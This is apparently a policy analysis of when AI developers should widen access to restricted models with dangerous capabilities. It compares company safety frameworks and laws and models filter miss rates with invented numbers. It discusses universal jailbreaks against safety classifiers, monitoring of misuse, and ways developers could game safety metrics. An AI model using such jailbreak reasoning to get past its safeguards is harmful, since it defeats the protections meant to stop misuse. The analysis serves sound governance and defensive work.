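A restricted start doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous, because the developer might instead be short of computing power or want a few large customers to find faults first. Depending on the reason, it would widen access once it has safeguards that withstand attack, has more processors, or has fixed enough faults. Google's preview of Argon would be comparable to those of Mythos and Astra only if Google is waiting for the safeguards.

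## What written policies and laws say about when to widen

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy on dangerous capabilities, mostly about whether a model needs protection before customers can use it. The policies are much less clear about how a developer should decide to admit a thousand customers instead of fifty, or to make a filter less strict.

### When a developer has to look again

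Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High ability in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. A model with Critical ability needs them during development too. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

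The framework requires OpenAI to review a model again after "any significant change in the deployment conditions" that makes its earlier report on the model's abilities or safeguards out of date. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing the weights and adding major features. Admitting more users and loosening a classifier aren't among the examples, but they should count if the earlier report relied on access being limited to a small, trusted group. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, decides unclear cases.

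The framework also required OpenAI to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI expected to update the framework before its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, it said it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and published the conditions for releasing it in the same announcement. Outsiders had not seen these conditions before that day, when OpenAI also said Astra had met them.

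Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for help with known biological and chemical weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research, but none for hacking. The cyber tiers in which Anthropic placed Mythos 5 and 5.2 aren't in this document. So Anthropic's main policy on catastrophic risk had little to do with its most important decisions about access in 2026.

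The policy also has different disclosure rules for new models and loosened safeguards. Anthropic has to publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it relaxes the biology filters on an existing model, it can generally wait to disclose this until its next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months. Anthropic promises to try hard to keep such changes from significantly raising the risk, but outsiders might not be able to judge a change until months after customers have started using it.

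Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were more specific. From October 2024, safeguards had to pass intensive red-teaming before Anthropic could offer a dangerous model to the general public, while access controls and monitoring were enough for trusted users. This came close to a rule for when to end a restricted preview. The May 2025 version let Anthropic deploy a model that had crossed a threshold once the company had put ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model didn't need stronger ones.

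Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. For known biological and chemical weapons, it now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, though it promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. That minimum is low for 2026, because participants in the 2025 public challenge found a universal jailbreak for an early version.

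Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, as Toh and Jain describe it. Under the February 2025 version, Google would make a model that had reached a threshold generally available only after an internal governance body had judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The rule required a decision at the right moment, before general release, but Google's own staff would decide what counted as adequate.

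### Who decides and who checks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Neither policy gives anyone outside the company a veto.

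Outside review is mostly optional too. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers get the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments could arrive after the decision. In November Anthropic said that it had met the research threshold as a company but that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed it, so it is unclear whether the review is now compulsory. OpenAI brings in outside testers if they are available and it decides a release warrants them.

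Anthropic also has a non-binding plan from October 2024, still on its website (Anthropic, 2026), under which it might choose early users based on their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use is. These criteria are reasonable for deciding whether to admit a particular company, but they don't help much with deciding when to stop checking companies one at a time.

OpenAI added another check in 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before external release. But external release is a single stage, whether the model goes to a few vetted testers or to everyone who pays for ChatGPT. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave a new hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers in its Daybreak Red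 tier and said that all approved customers in the tier would get it over the coming weeks. The article mentions no result that would change this timetable.

Vague commitments are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and a company that copied the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. None of the twelve reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores cover only written policies, and what companies do may be better or worse. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was scored.

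Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of risk with a measure of control, so that if the risk measure reaches a set level, the control measure must reach one too. A developer could apply this to widening access by promising, for example, to give a model to no more than 500 organisations until experts have tested its filters for 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

### When a rival releases first

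OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

If every company followed the last of these rules, they couldn't weaken each other's safeguards, because none could drop below the others. But a single careless company could lower the minimum for everyone. If that company's filters stopped only half of all attacks, OpenAI could let its own filters fall from stopping 99% to stopping 51% and still be more protective. Only OpenAI's judgment about the overall risk would prevent this.

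In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. Its remaining promises to delay cover only models past the automated-research threshold. They apply while Anthropic has a significant lead, or when all its rivals at that level can show strong protections that Anthropic hasn't yet matched.

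Anthropic's argument is plausible, but any company can use it at any time. The best check on it is a rule that the board and the Trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report if rivals' behaviour plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This makes the argument harder to use casually, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. Google DeepMind similarly said in 2025 that whether it adopts its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

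### What the law can stop

| Rule | What it does | Can it stop a widening? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Sets up voluntary government testing | No |
| US export controls | Require a licence for foreign users if the Commerce Department demands one | Yes, though the legal basis is disputed |
| EU AI Act | Makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, but only by intervening, since developers don't need permission in advance |
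| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers publish a safety framework | No, but the state can fine them for breaking it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Sets similar duties | No |

Export controls are the only rules in the table that a government used in 2026 to decide who could have a model. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used them this way for Mythos 5 in June. The executive order wouldn't have let him do this, because the testing it sets up is voluntary.

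The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is clearer than the one Lutnick relied on, but the Commission would normally use it after something had gone wrong.

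SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's voluntary policy, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This could discourage precise promises, because it would be much easier to prove that a company broke a promise not to widen access until fewer than one in 1,000 attacks succeeded than to prove that it failed to make "a strong argument". A law that enforces developers' own policies works well only if it also specifies what those policies must contain.

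*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that regulators decide whether to authorise the release of potentially high-risk models. They would rely on independent tests and could demand more testing, more safeguards or further training. Toh and Jain propose that an independent body certify who may use which systems. They argue that developers classify their own models quickly but without verification, while legal thresholds are coarse and slow to change.

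Advance approval suits a single launch better than a gradual one. Anthropic widened access to its strongest models at least half a dozen times between July and November 2026, and a regulator that took two months to approve each step would have become the main cause of delay. A regulator might do better to approve a plan once, with a measurable condition for each step, and then check whether the developer has met each condition.

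A plan for widening access could draw on five kinds of evidence: the strength of the safeguards, the marginal risk, defenders' progress, what happened during the preview, and the developer's ability to withdraw access.

### How many attacks get through

OpenAI's framework lists three claims that a developer can make in a safety case about misuse: robust safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help, monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or the people with access won't try to misuse the model. In a restricted preview, the developer can rely mostly on the third claim. It can hardly rely on that claim once the model is generally available, so a safety case written for the preview can't also justify opening the model to the public.

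OpenAI requires a measurable threshold for how well each safeguard must work, though it published no such figures for Astra. It also expects to reuse many safeguards across releases with little new stress-testing. That saves effort when the models are similar but is risky when the new model is much stronger.

An example with invented numbers shows what a threshold would have to cover. Suppose 100 malicious users each try 100 times to get Heron, the hypothetical model described earlier, to help with an attack. If Heron's filters miss 1% of attempts, 100 will succeed on average, compared with 10 if the filters miss 0.1%. The lower miss rate also reduces the number of users who succeed at least once from about 63 to about 10, and that number matters more if a single answer is enough to do serious damage.

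Stricter filters also block more honest customers. Suppose these customers send a million harmless requests over the same period. The filters that miss 1% of attacks block 0.5% of these requests, and the filters that miss 0.1% block 2%. The stricter filters block 15,000 more harmless requests and stop 90 more attacks, or about 167 mistaken blocks for each additional attack stopped. The stricter filters are worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 167 times as much harm as a mistaken block. An attack on a hospital easily does that much harm, but help in finding a trivial flaw may not.

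This assumes that misses are independent. A universal jailbreak would violate that assumption, because one user could find it and tell the other 99. Suppose this has a 10% chance of happening at the start of the period, and the jailbreak works on 90% of attempts with either set of filters. If it happens, there will be 9,000 successes.

| Average number of successes (invented numbers) | Filters miss 1% | Filters miss 0.1% |
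|---|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak | 100 | 10 |
| 10% chance of a universal jailbreak that stays open | 990 | 909 |
| The same, but the developer closes it after a tenth of the attempts | 189 | 100 |

If the jailbreak stays open, filters with a tenth of the miss rate reduce the average number of successful attempts by only 8%. With these stricter filters, closing the jailbreak after a tenth of the attempts reduces the average by 89%. A developer in this position should spend its next month detecting and fixing jailbreaks faster, even if a lower miss rate would look better in a system card.

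A developer can also make its miss rate look better by choosing easy attacks. If it tests 9,900 clumsy attacks that all fail and 100 expert attacks, half of which succeed, its overall miss rate is only 0.5%. A rule would be harder to game if it used the shortest time any of several independent teams needed to find a universal jailbreak, as long as the teams attacked the same model and filters that customers would get.

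### Marginal risk

Testers could measure marginal risk by giving the same harmful tasks to the new model, with its safeguards on, and to the best publicly available tools, then counting how many more tasks the new model completes. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks makes a similar comparison. The result depends heavily on the tasks. If they are so easy that the existing tools also complete them all, or so hard that the new model completes none, the new model will appear to add no risk.

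The choice of comparison also matters. OpenAI compared the full GPT-2 with a version it had released three months earlier, but OpenAI and Anthropic now use older baselines for some biology thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A fixed baseline shows how much total risk has risen, but it exaggerates how much a restriction can still prevent once rivals have released similar models. A developer deciding whether to widen access should therefore publish comparisons with both a fixed baseline and recently released models.

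### Defenders' progress

A preview meant to give defenders time could end once they have fixed a set share of the serious flaws the model found. Such a rule would have suited GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI used the model to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches, according to CNA. It could have promised to wait until most Linux users had fixes for those 304 before giving the model to more customers.

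A developer could game a percentage like this by changing what it counts. In Anthropic's figures from May, the 75 patches amounted to 14% of the serious flaws it had reported to maintainers. Including confirmed flaws that it hadn't yet reported lowers the share to about 6%. A company in a hurry could improve its score by reporting flaws more slowly, even though defenders need them reported quickly. Counting every confirmed flaw, and counting users who have installed the patch rather than patches published, would remove most of this incentive. The rule would also need a final date, in case maintainers are slow.

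### The record during the preview

A developer could estimate how much misuse its monitoring catches by paying people to pose as ordinary customers and try to misuse the model. If monitors catch four out of ten of these testers and also catch two real offenders, there were probably about five real offenders. Reporting only the two who were caught would be truthful but would probably leave out about three others.

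A developer could most easily get a clean record by admitting friendly customers, keeping little of their traffic and ending the preview early, and outsiders would struggle to notice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the use and effects of models after release are among the subjects developers disclose least about. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed many of the questions and added new companies.

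Such records can also look fine when a jailbreak exists. In the universal jailbreak example, even if the preview had as many attackers as the public release, nine times out of ten nobody would find the jailbreak during the preview.

### Ability to withdraw access

A developer that hosts its model could run drills to test how well it can withdraw access. It could plant a simulated attack and time how long staff take to notice it, close the account and block the technique for all other users. It should also check every route to the model, including cloud companies and partners' products, because an attacker needs only one that stays open.

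A drill held on a quiet afternoon with staff who expect it will make a shutdown look faster than it would be in an emergency. It also can't test whether managers would be willing to switch off a model that large customers depend on. Each widening makes that decision harder, so a developer may become less likely to withdraw a model even though it still can. The developer could reduce this problem by keeping an older model ready to take over and by reserving the right in customer contracts to suspend access without notice.

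Good results elsewhere shouldn't make up for a poor result here, because the developer needs this ability to correct any mistakes about its filters, the marginal risk or the pace of patching.
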